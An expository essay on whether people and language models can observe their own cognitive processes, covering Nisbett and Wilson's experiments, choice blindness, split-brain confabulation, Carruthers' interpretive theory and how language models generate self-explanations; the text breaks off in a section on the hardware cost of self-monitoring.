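# Can a System Observe Its Own Cognitive Processes? Self-Knowledge in People and Artificial Agents

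## What does it mean for a system to observe its own processing?

Self-knowledge is what someone knows about their own thoughts, feelings, habits and reasons. Philosophers have often treated it as more secure than knowledge of the outside world, and the first experimental psychologists based their science on it. Later researchers asked whether people can observe the processes that produce their thoughts and actions, or know only the results. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they also produce fluent accounts of how they reached an answer.

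*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of psychological experiments, uses an example from the psychologist George Miller to show how hard it is to observe one's own processing. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, the answer comes at once. When asked how they found it, they can usually say little more than "it just came to me". They notice the name, but not how their brain found it among the thousands of names they know.

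A product is the thought or action that a person or machine ends up with, and a process is the series of steps that leads to it. When someone recalls a familiar name, the name is the product and the search for it is the process. A process is transparent to a system if the system can find out how the process runs, either while performing it or afterward, and opaque if it cannot. For most people, retrieving a familiar name is opaque, even when the name itself is clear.

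People can easily mistake a product of their thinking for the process that produced it. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he knew exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be the same. But the uncle's surname was itself an intermediate product, and he didn't explain how he had retrieved it. Someone can correctly remember a series of intermediate results without knowing what led from each to the next.

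Opacity also comes in degrees. In *The Stream of Consciousness* (1892), William James described the "intensely active" gap in consciousness when a name will not come. The person rejects wrong names as soon as somebody suggests them. The gap left by "Spalding" feels different from the gap left by "Bowles", and sometimes the rhythm or first letter is there without the rest. So a slow search can leave signs that a fast one does not. More recent experiments, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, suggest that people can report some intermediate steps of simple tasks, such as where their attention went during a visual search. One therefore has to ask about each process separately. Nisbett and Wilson criticised their own side on similar grounds. Miller and others had extended claims about perception and memory to judgement and choice without data, so Nisbett and Wilson turned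 to experiments to provide it.

### Three routes to self-knowledge

A system might learn about its own processing in at least three ways. It might have access from within, watch its own activity in the world, or examine its mechanism with instruments.

Introspection is learning about one's own states or processes from within, without inferring them from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024) gives three minimum conditions for the term as philosophers now use it. Introspection must produce judgements about mental states or processes, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or has just happened. Someone who sees their angry face in the mirror and concludes that they are angry has not introspected, because they could learn about another person's anger in the same way. Philosophers disagree about further conditions, but many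 accept detection, which requires that the state exist before the judgement and help to cause it. One can leave open whether a machine's internal states are mental and still ask whether information about them reaches the machine's reports by an internal path.

Introspection, where it works, gives privileged access, a way of learning about oneself that an outside observer with the same public evidence does not have. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have some privileged access. In most cases, a person knows their own history, current sensations and focus of attention better than any observer could. But Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this access extends to processes. They also pointed out that a man who knows he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back may use that private knowledge to explain his irritation at a party better than a bystander would, without observing how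 the irritation arose. Outperforming an observer on a test of self-knowledge is therefore weaker evidence of access to processes than it seems.

The second route, watching one's own activity, needs no inner view. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished introspection from reflection in *Varieties of Self-Reference* (1986). The artificial intelligence researchers David Chapman and Philip Agre explained the distinction in *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity* (1987), which Chapman later republished on his website Meaningness. In their summary, introspection is thinking about yourself by accessing your own data structures, the form in which you store information, while reflection is thinking about the relationship between yourself and the world.

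Smith gives the example of realising at a dinner party that he is repeating himself, and shutting up. He could have discovered this by going over his own actions, but Chapman and Agre thought it much more likely that he noticed the other guests' bored faces. They argued that reflection mostly "goes out through the world", with other people and things serving as a mirror, whereas theorists had traditionally assumed that it requires introspection.

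When Chapman alphabetised his disorderly spice shelf, he found that he owned fourteen bottles of galangal. Every few months he had gone to an Asian food shop, remembered that galangal was hard to find, and bought another bottle. Each purchase made sense to him at the time, but the habit of buying a bottle on every visit was not represented anywhere in his head. The bottles on the shelf were evidence of the habit, but Chapman and Agre concluded that introspection would not have revealed it even if he had been good at introspecting. The habit was an interactional process, a pattern of activity that involves both an agent and its surroundings, in this case a shopper, a shop and a disorderly shelf.

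Imagination falls somewhere between inner access and watching one's own behavior. A person can picture a situation, observe what they would do in it, vary the details and build a model of their own reasoning. According to Chapman and Agre, this gives partial introspective access, since the person learns what they would do but "won't know quite how or why". The model is also limited by how well they can imagine the world's response, so they have to keep checking it against experience.

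Chapman described the paper as an informal explanation of a framework, with no results to report. By his account, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose work had heavily influenced the pair, told them that practically everything in it was wrong, and Chapman came to agree. Neither the distinction between introspection and reflection nor the example of the fourteen bottles depends on their theory of how minds work.

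The remaining route is to use instruments. A person can look at a scan of their own brain, and an engineer can record the numbers inside an artificial neural network. Using those numbers to find out how the network produces its output is called interpretability. People have no special access to their own processing through an instrument, because a patient looking at the scan sees what the doctor sees and probably understands less of it. But instruments can be used to check the other routes. When someone's account of their own mental processes conflicts with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence, cognitive scientists side with the model, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

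Readings alone are not enough, though. Smith (1984) argued in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that a reflective computer system must be able to refer to its own operations and structures, and also needs a theory that makes sense of them. He was then using "reflective" more broadly, for any system able to reason about itself. Similarly, almost no one could interpret a complete list of the firing rates in their own brain.

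### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report is any statement that a person or model makes about its own states, processes or dispositions. A report is accurate if it matches what the system does, and grounded if the state or process it describes helped cause it. Reports often have both properties, but they can have only one.

Suppose a stranger walks up to a woman, hits her and walks away. If someone later asks whether she likes him, she will say no, because he hit her, and she will be right about the reason. Nisbett and Wilson used this case to argue that people can explain a response correctly without having observed the process behind it. Everybody knows that people dislike those who hit them, so a bystander would have given the same explanation. If she too relied on this common knowledge, her report is accurate but not grounded in observation of her own processing. Her being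 right does not settle whether she did, so separating grounded reports from good guesses takes further tests.

A self-report might depend on the right internal state and still misdescribe it, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees high is wrong even though the temperature causes its reading.

Some reports become true by being made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says in silent inner speech that they are saying certain words in silent inner speech. The statement is correct, and nobody else could know it in the same way, but the speaker has created the fact rather than detected it. Many philosophers would hesitate to call that introspection.

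Confabulation is giving an invented explanation of one's own behaviour while believing it to be true. Chapman and Agre suspected that much everyday explanation is of this kind. In their view, people are good at rationalising their actions afterwards, but the rationalisations have no causal connection to the activity. They did not test this. A confabulated explanation can still name the real cause by luck, which is another reason to distinguish accuracy from grounding.

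### Two other meanings of "transparent"

Philosophers use "transparent" in ways that are easy to confuse with the definition above. For Martin Heidegger, as Chapman and Agre present him, everyday activity with tools and equipment is transparent when it goes well, meaning that it goes unnoticed. An experienced driver, for example, can think about something else while driving. This is close to the opposite of being open to inspection, and a skill can be transparent in Heidegger's sense even if the person who has it has no idea how it works.

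The other meaning comes from the theory of self-knowledge. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you do not search your mind for a belief. You consider the state of the world, just as you would if the question were simply whether there will be a war. Alex Byrne turned the observation into a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as: "If P, believe that you believe that P." To find out whether you believe it is raining, look out of the window, and if it is raining, conclude that you believe so. Belief is transparent in this sense because one looks through it at the thing it is about. The method may be a good one for learning what one believes. It does not tell anyone how they came to believe it, so it delivers a product and leaves the process where it was. (The encyclopedia warns of yet another use of the word, for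 the idea that a mental state makes itself known to whoever has it.)

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each token on the list is to come next. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these runs.

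In each pass, the model turns every token into a long row of numbers and sends the rows through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer mixes information from the rows of earlier tokens into each row, then transforms each row separately. The model converts the last layer's output for the final token into probabilities for the next token.

A network's processing involves two kinds of numbers, activations and weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes while handling a particular input, and they change with every input. Weights determine how it computes them and normally stay fixed after training. For example, if one small part of a layer receives 3 and 2, multiplies them by 0.5 and −1 respectively, and adds the results, it outputs −0.5. Here 3, 2 and −0.5 are activations, and 0.5 and −1 are weights. A large model has many billions of weights.

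In the first and longest phase of training, an automatic procedure runs the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Much of that text is by people describing how they think, decide and feel, so a model can learn to write a convincing description of thinking whether or not it accurately describes the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that changes how the model behaves. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and experimenters can use it to give a model a habit that they know about in advance. Fine-tuning alters the weights but leaves no record in the text that the model later receives.

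Many recent models write a passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The model reads the trace's tokens back as it continues, so they can affect everything that follows. The trace is therefore both a product of many separate passes and part of the longer process that leads to the answer. Like the uncle's surname, each line may be a real step toward the answer and still show nothing of the layer-by-layer computation that produced it.

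When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, the model generates the explanation one token at a time, just as it generated the answer. This procedure does not guarantee that the explanation depends on the activations behind the answer, but such dependence is possible because, in the usual design, later passes can draw on activations from earlier tokens in the same text. The weights shape every pass, but they are not ordinarily part of the model's input. A model can also reread its own output, which is a narrow form of observing its own activity. Researchers can inspect a model's activations and weights far more completely than anyone can inspect a living brain.

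The ambiguity of "itself" weakens the comparison with people. A person who explains a decision is the same individual who made it, with a body and memories that connect the two moments. For a language model, "itself" could mean the fixed weights, one run of the model over one conversation, or the helpful assistant character that fine-tuning has taught it to present. A statement may be true of one of these and false of the others.

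## Can people report why they judged and acted as they did?

To check a person's explanation of their own behaviour, a psychologist needs separate evidence of the real cause, which an experiment can provide. The experimenter changes one detail for a randomly chosen group of participants and leaves it unchanged for the rest. If the two groups behave differently, the detail caused the difference. The experimenter can then ask participants why they behaved as they did and see whether they mention the detail.

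Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier studies that allowed this comparison and ran several small ones themselves. They concluded that people often cannot say how a particular stimulus affected their judgement. They suggested that people may explain themselves by judging which causes seem plausible, without consulting any memory of the process. On this view, an explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

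### Word pairs, stockings and a swinging cord

In the word-pair study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and later did a word-association task. The experimenters had chosen some of the pairs to prompt particular answers. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs made the expected answers more common, raising their frequency from 10% to 20% on average. When the students explained each answer immediately afterwards, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the list. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

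When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But these answers didn't track the real influence. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence from each pair with the number they estimated it had swayed. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, so no students reported an influence from some effective pairs, while for others, far more students reported one than the pair was estimated to have swayed.

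In the stocking study, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. The experimenters weren't sure why position mattered, but they guessed that people were following a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see.

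People also reported being influenced by details that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

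In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Most said that the idea had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Maier had shown some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. So even the people who correctly named the swinging cord may have been picking the cause that seemed most likely.

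Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies therefore cannot show how often people explain themselves wrongly in everyday life. They added that their own predictions about which stimuli would matter had been no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Explanations an outsider could have given

If people do not observe the causes of their judgements, their explanations must have another source, which Nisbett and Wilson thought was mostly shared beliefs about what causes what. Most people believe that worry keeps people awake and that a fine weave makes a good stocking, but few believe that people prefer the stocking at the right-hand end of a table. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who has only heard about an experiment should give the same explanations as the people who took part in it.

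Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered short general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

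The table shows how closely the average answers matched. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

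The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, a quality for which the culture has fairly clear rules about what should count. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports did not indicate what had influenced them, and the observers did no better or worse.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a person's report of an influence shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. This standard is stricter than requiring a correct report, and it tests for privileged access.

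The .99 agreement between readers and observers on intelligence is weak evidence of how the readers reached their answers, because any two people who answer correctly will agree, whatever method each used. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the readers were not observing what had influenced them, since a reader who could observe it would have no reason to make the same mistakes as somebody who had never opened the file.

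The paper's cautious claim is that any access people have to their mental processes is too limited for them to report accurately what influenced them, even when they are asked seconds later. Its bolder claim is that even correct reports do not come from observing the process. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about their processes. Testing that, they wrote, would require interrupting people during a process and coaching them in introspection. Maier's professor may really have pictured the monkeys, but the picture, like the uncle's surname, was an intermediate product, and he didn't report how he got from it to a weight on a cord.

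### Objections to the tests and to the claim

A year later, the social psychologists Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They objected that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the job-application experiment and found what they regarded as clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own processes.

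One weakness is that each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. With five pairs, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be significant by the usual test. The .11 for flexibility is therefore compatible both with quite accurate reports and with badly wrong ones. The .77 and .84 in the other column also fall short of the threshold. The averages also hide differences between individuals. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how much the spilled coffee had changed her own rating or identify a woman who had judged her own case correctly.

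Smith and Miller also objected that the original paper defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to detect. In the word-pair study, for example, about 20% of the students who had learned a relevant pair gave the expected answer, but about 10% would have given it anyway. A student who says "Tide" because his mother uses it may be telling the truth. The experimenters can tell that the pair made a difference by comparing two groups, but the student has only his own experience to go on. Nisbett and Wilson partly accepted this objection. They wrote that the stimuli they varied may have been necessary without being sufficient, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

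Another complaint was that no evidence could prove the claim wrong. A mistaken report counts against access, and a correct one counts as a lucky use of a causal theory. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, since reports more accurate than the observers' would be evidence of access. But a participant may be more accurate only because of private knowledge that the observers lack, like the man who loathes being slapped on the back, so even that result would not settle whether people have access.

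There was also a suspicion that Nisbett and Wilson's claim served to protect attribution theory, which Nisbett had helped to develop. The theory explains behaviour by the causes to which people assign their feelings. In one of its experiments, insomniacs took a dummy pill that supposedly caused alertness, and reported falling asleep 28% sooner than on earlier nights. According to the theory, they blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of on their worries. But when the experimenters asked, almost all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. Smith and Miller pointed out that such denials are a problem for the theory unless people cannot report their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson replied that even if the theory is wrong about the process, something about the pill changed how people slept, and nobody mentioned the pill. This is a good defence of their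 cautious claim, but it doesn't support the theory.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raised the concern that participants say what they think the experimenter expects. It concluded that Nisbett and Wilson's data did not hold up when such pressures were analysed, and that the similarity between participants' and observers' answers was a confounded test. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that people might have said a literary passage affected them because the question seemed to invite that answer, or denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Neither explanation fits the word-pair study very well, since mentioning a list that everyone had just memorised would not have looked foolish.

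The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in reply that people can report what they have attended to, as long as it is still in short-term memory. If they are asked too late, or about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. On this account, "What were you thinking just then?" is a better question than "Why did you do that?", and the best time to ask is while the person is still at work, as in the think-aloud method. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their 1984 defence of verbal reports and Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism as typical of a polarised debate.

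The two sides disagree less than that suggests. Ericsson and Simon's account predicts most of the failures. Shoppers were looking at the stockings, not thinking about their position, and a student who said "Tide" need not have had the ocean in mind when answering. Delay can hardly be the main problem, because the questions usually came within seconds or minutes. The account also predicts that people can report accurately on tasks they carry out by attending to one thing after another.

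Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, found support for such a boundary. They partly repeated the job-application experiment and added a condition in which participants had to memorise the material instead of forming an impression of the person. Only the participants who were forming an impression lacked access to what had influenced their judgements. An impression builds up while someone reads, whereas a person who has been memorising may have to form a judgement afterwards from the facts they recall. They would then have those facts in mind as they judged, which may be why they could report which ones had influenced them.

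### Choice blindness

Experiments that compare groups can show that position influenced shoppers in general, but not that any particular shopper gave a false explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify individuals who did.

In each of fifteen rounds, a participant looked at photographs of two women's faces, for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked, and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in some rounds, explained the choice. In three rounds, the photograph they picked up was of the woman they had rejected. The experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the opposite face, and he covered the original with his sleeve as he pushed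 the hidden card across.

The experimenters excluded two of the 120 participants because they saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. When Johansson and colleagues added every switch that participants identified in an interview afterwards, including possible guesses, total detection was at most 26%. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference to detection.

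Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched scored participants' explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participant had never made. Some reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he chose the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. Others could only have come from the original choice, as when someone holding the picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many of the rest were too general to assign to either face.

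Participants who explain a choice by citing the hair of the woman they rejected cannot be reporting what caused it. This is more direct evidence of an ungrounded report than any difference between groups, but it concerns what people do after being deceived. A moment before the switch, someone who had noticed the smile of the woman they chose might have given a true reason. Johansson and colleagues did not doubt that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if the task had been to look for them.

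Detection rates vary widely in later studies. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) reports that participants detected 40.5% of 264 altered ratings. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), only about 10% of adolescent participants spoke up at the time, but more than half detected the switch in retrospect. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), which studied decisions such as picking a person out of a line-up, reports detection rates of 18.9% at the time and 60.9% by the end. In the last two studies, many participants mentioned the switch only when asked.

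Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, investigated that silence. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. After eight of the choices, the screen showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant explained the choice. Participants reported 56.4% of these switches at the time. After learning about the manipulation, they looked at all the pairs again and identified 84.45% of the switched ones, with few false alarms. Only 10 people reported the first switch when it happened, but 31 identified it later.

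The experimenters also measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after switched photographs even when the participant had said nothing. Ten people never reported a switch during the experiment, but all ten identified some afterwards. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

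This is a serious challenge to the usual reading of choice blindness, because some of these people were knowingly playing along rather than confabulating. But the evidence of hidden detection does not settle what happened in 2005, though Grassi and colleagues call it conclusive. Their participants had more time to look at the switched picture, and the switch involved no sleight of hand. Someone who remembers both the photograph they chose and the one they saw can also work out afterwards that a switch took place, without having noticed it at the time. A widening pupil shows that something registered, but the person may not have known what it was.

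The original experimenters also looked for hidden detection, but less thoroughly. They let only people who said they had noticed something sort through the photographs, whereas Grassi and colleagues gave everyone the memory test. The true rate of choice blindness is therefore probably lower than the early figures suggest, but it is unlikely to be zero. It is hard to explain why someone who knew he was holding the wrong photograph would praise the woman's dark hair with as much conviction as he had shown for his real choices.

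### Split-brain patients

The best-known cases of confabulation come from patients whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Afterwards, an experimenter can flash a picture to the left of where the patient is looking, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, so the patient cannot say what the picture was, but the right hemisphere can still respond by moving the left hand.

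In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. by showing a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asking him to choose matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow was the obvious reason for the shovel, but his left hemisphere, which was producing the answer, had not seen it. In a similar test, an experimenter flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

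Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person finds themselves doing. The cases show that someone can explain an action fluently, without feeling that they are guessing, even when the part of the brain that is talking has no access to the cause. Part of the explanation can still be right. P.S. was presumably right about why he chose the chicken, since his speaking hemisphere had seen the claw.

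People with intact brains may well explain their actions in the same way, but they aren't necessarily as ignorant of the causes. Surgery had cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached the parts of P.S.'s brain that produced speech, and most people still have that route. Unlike P.S., Nisbett and Wilson's students could recite the word pairs and failed only to connect them with their answers. The split-brain patients were also few, and had lived with severe epilepsy before their operations.

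### From wrong reports to missing access

The experiments show that people can explain their choices without access to the causes, but not that they always do. Similarly, psychologists can lead people to remember events that never happened, and nobody concludes from this that people never remember anything. However, people explain choices they never made as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, so confidence and detail, the usual grounds for believing an explanation, don't show that the person had access to the causes. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility, as a radical reading of their results, that confabulation is the norm and that anyone who claims a report is truthful has to argue for it. Their data don't require that reading, because some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen.

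In a 1980 textbook, Nisbett and Lee Ross wrote that a mental process "cannot be observed but only inferred", because causes in general are unobservable. That would rule out access to every mental process, and Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, found the argument peculiar because nobody needs experiments to show that people cannot observe something unobservable. They described a more modest possibility, in which people are aware of the thoughts and feelings they have while deciding and infer which of them led to the decision. Both the person and an outsider would have to infer the cause, but the person would have more evidence. A process could then be partly transparent even if nobody can observe one thought causing another. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people have to infer even their thoughts and feelings.

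Researchers can test whether people's extra information helps them. In the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had some idea of how heavily they weighed different facts, but they might have been repeating what their training taught them. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker to describe his neighbour's weighting as well as his own. If his description of the neighbour predicts his own decisions equally well, his self-report adds nothing.

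The better evidence that people have access to their own mental processes comes from much simpler tasks, such as judging how likely it is that they got a perceptual decision right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question whether this kind of self-monitoring is continuous with knowing why one likes a person or chose a job. Evidence from simple tasks should therefore not count for much as a reason to trust someone's explanation of a complicated judgement.

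In surveys by Kozuch and Nichols, people overestimated how much access they had to their own mental events, particularly decisions, though they did not assume they had access to all of them. Similarly, of the people who missed every switch in the 2005 card trick, 84% said they would have noticed one. Everyday experience does little to correct this overestimate. Nisbett and Wilson gave the example of an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. He can always find something stressful in his life to support the theory, and if he sleeps soundly during the worst week of his life, he can decide that the stress wore him out.

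## What limits a system's access to its own working?

The way a system is built can prevent it from observing one of its own processes. The driver of a car without a fuel gauge can't see how much fuel is left, but the manufacturer could have fitted a gauge. This is a limit of design, whereas a limit of principle would remain however the system was built. When people fail to report what influenced them, the failure alone doesn't show which kind of limit caused it. The difference matters for machines because a machine with different connections might escape a limit of design.

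### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes a design limit on people's self-knowledge in his interpretive sensory-access theory. People can work out what others believe, want and intend from what they say and do, an ability psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers argues that the same faculty produces everything people know about their own beliefs, judgements and decisions. In his view, this faculty has no direct connection to the systems that form those states. It receives only sensory material, including the mind's own images and inner speech, and interprets it much as it would interpret someone else's words and gestures.

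*Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters, 2013) uses the example of a smoker who hears himself say in his head, "I'll stop smoking," to explain why the theory does not count the sentence as the decision. The words would change nothing unless he also understood them and had resolved to act on them. That resolve is unconscious, and he learns of it by interpreting the sentence.

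Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who doubted that people observe the processes behind their judgements. He denies direct access even to the judgements. But he exempts sensations, images and some feelings, such as a current feeling of wanting something, so a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the title of his 2011 book, *The Opacity of Mind*, potentially misleading. The review adds that the theory rules out infallible self-knowledge but is compatible with people knowing their own attitudes more reliably than other people's. Carruthers grants that people often have more evidence about themselves, but points out that more evidence doesn't always lead to more reliable conclusions.

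Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher university fees. On a later questionnaire, those who believe they chose freely report weaker opposition to higher fees, while those who believe they had little choice do not, although their essays are typically just as good. According to Carruthers, the free choosers feel bad about arguing for something harmful, and they pick whichever answer relieves the feeling. If the questionnaire first asks how important the issue is, they say it matters little, and then report the same opposition as before. He argues that if they could observe their real opinion while stating another, they would know they were lying and would feel worse.

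The philosopher Dominic Murphy, who generally agrees with Carruthers, suggested that these people may really have changed their minds when asked. People often form opinions for irrational reasons and can then report them correctly. Carruthers replied that nobody had described a mechanism by which a question would erase one belief and install another. That is a fair objection to Murphy's explanation, but the experiments still don't show what the participants believed just before they answered.

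Carruthers proposes that people do not notice they are interpreting themselves because the mindreading faculty uses a shortcut. It assumes that if a person thinks they are in a mental state, they are, so it accepts its first interpretation without further checks. Inner speech also rarely seems ambiguous, because the concepts that produced a sentence are still active when the faculty interprets it. Someone who has been thinking about money does not wonder whether "bank" in their inner speech means the side of a river.

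The philosopher Georges Rey suggested instead that the mind may tag some of its representations, much as computers mark files with endings such as .doc and .jpg to show what kind of program produced them. People could then tell a doubt from a hope by its tag. Rey describes lying awake with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle, images of Paris and a sudden memory of a trifling encounter with a neighbour. He has no behaviour to interpret, yet he is confident that he is savouring the prospect of Paris and resents the neighbour. Carruthers compared this to a telephone call, in which one can hear a friend's hopes and doubts from speech alone. The comparison suits thoughts that come in sentences better than it suits a bare image of Paris, which could accompany longing or regret, although the feeling that comes with the image might show which.

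Rey also argued that mistakes do not prove an ability is missing, since people who are concentrating on one thing often fail to see another in front of them, yet are not blind. Carruthers replied that the pattern of mistakes matters, because people misjudge their own attitudes when they get cues that would mislead them about someone else's. But a person who usually read their tags, and interpreted themselves only when distracted, could make the same mistakes. Carruthers rejects mixed accounts of this kind because their defenders have not said when people would use each method. Frankish (2009), in *How we know our conscious minds*, thinks Carruthers was too quick to reject one such account, on which people interpret their unconscious thoughts and introspect their conscious ones.

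Ordinary beliefs raise a further problem. People who are asked whether there are clowns on Jupiter say no at once, without consulting their behaviour. Carruthers agrees that the answer comes straight from memory, but thinks that people know they hold the belief only after hearing themselves express it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether they need to hear it first. People can reason from one fact to another without first observing their own judgement, so it is unclear why they could not reason from "there are no clowns on Jupiter" to "I believe there are none".

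Peters, who is sympathetic to the theory, found a harder case for it in neurology. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that makes purposeful movements they cannot control. At dinner, one woman's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and later grabbed her brother's ice cream, to her dismay. Patients with utilization behaviour also act compulsively on objects around them, such as brushing their teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is there, but they see nothing strange in it. If people learn their intentions only by interpreting their behaviour, the theory has to explain why such similar behaviour leads to such different self-reports. The mindreading faculty may be intact in the first disorder and damaged in the second, and there is some evidence for that. But one patient had both disorders, and he was troubled by his anarchic left hand but not by the utilization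 behaviour of his right. Peters argued that one faculty cannot be both intact and damaged, so people must have some other way of knowing what they intend.

A defender of the theory could reply that the faculty is intact but receives different information about each hand. The brain normally predicts how a movement will feel, and the movement can seem foreign if the sensation doesn't match. Damage might disturb the signal from this comparison for one hand only. Peters thought the comparison mechanism was largely intact in both disorders, but he allowed that some explanation of this general kind might work. A single patient is also weak evidence against the theory.

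His other criticism concerns an experiment that Carruthers's book cites as evidence. In 1992, Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked people to lift either index finger when they heard a click, and magnetically stimulated one side of the motor cortex. People tended to lift the finger on the opposite side. According to the book, the participants claimed they had been aware of deciding to lift it. Peters found no such claim in the original paper, which reports only that 80% of the participants were unaware of any effect on their choices. In another study, weak electrical stimulation of a related motor area gave patients an urge to move a specific body part. So even if the participants had reported wanting to lift that finger, they might have been right.

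Carruthers and Rey disagree about which connections human brains have. Neither needs to claim that a mind could not have been connected differently.

### The cost of extra connections

A system might lack inner access simply because that access requires extra hardware. In their 1987 paper on Meaningness, Chapman and Agre proposed that the mind runs on a very large number of simple processors, whose connections are much harder to create than to use. In such a system, one part can use a value computed in another only if the two are already connected. The connections that produce everyday behaviour go where that behaviour needs them, so the system needs extra connections and processors to examine its own data structures.

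An ordinary computer avoids most of this extra hardware because the same circuits can fetch the contents of any numbered location in its memory. A program can therefore inspect other programs without new wiring. On Chapman and Agre's hardware, monitoring a thousand processors separately would take a thousand more connections, plus processors to handle the incoming signals. Monitoring those added processors would take still more hardware.

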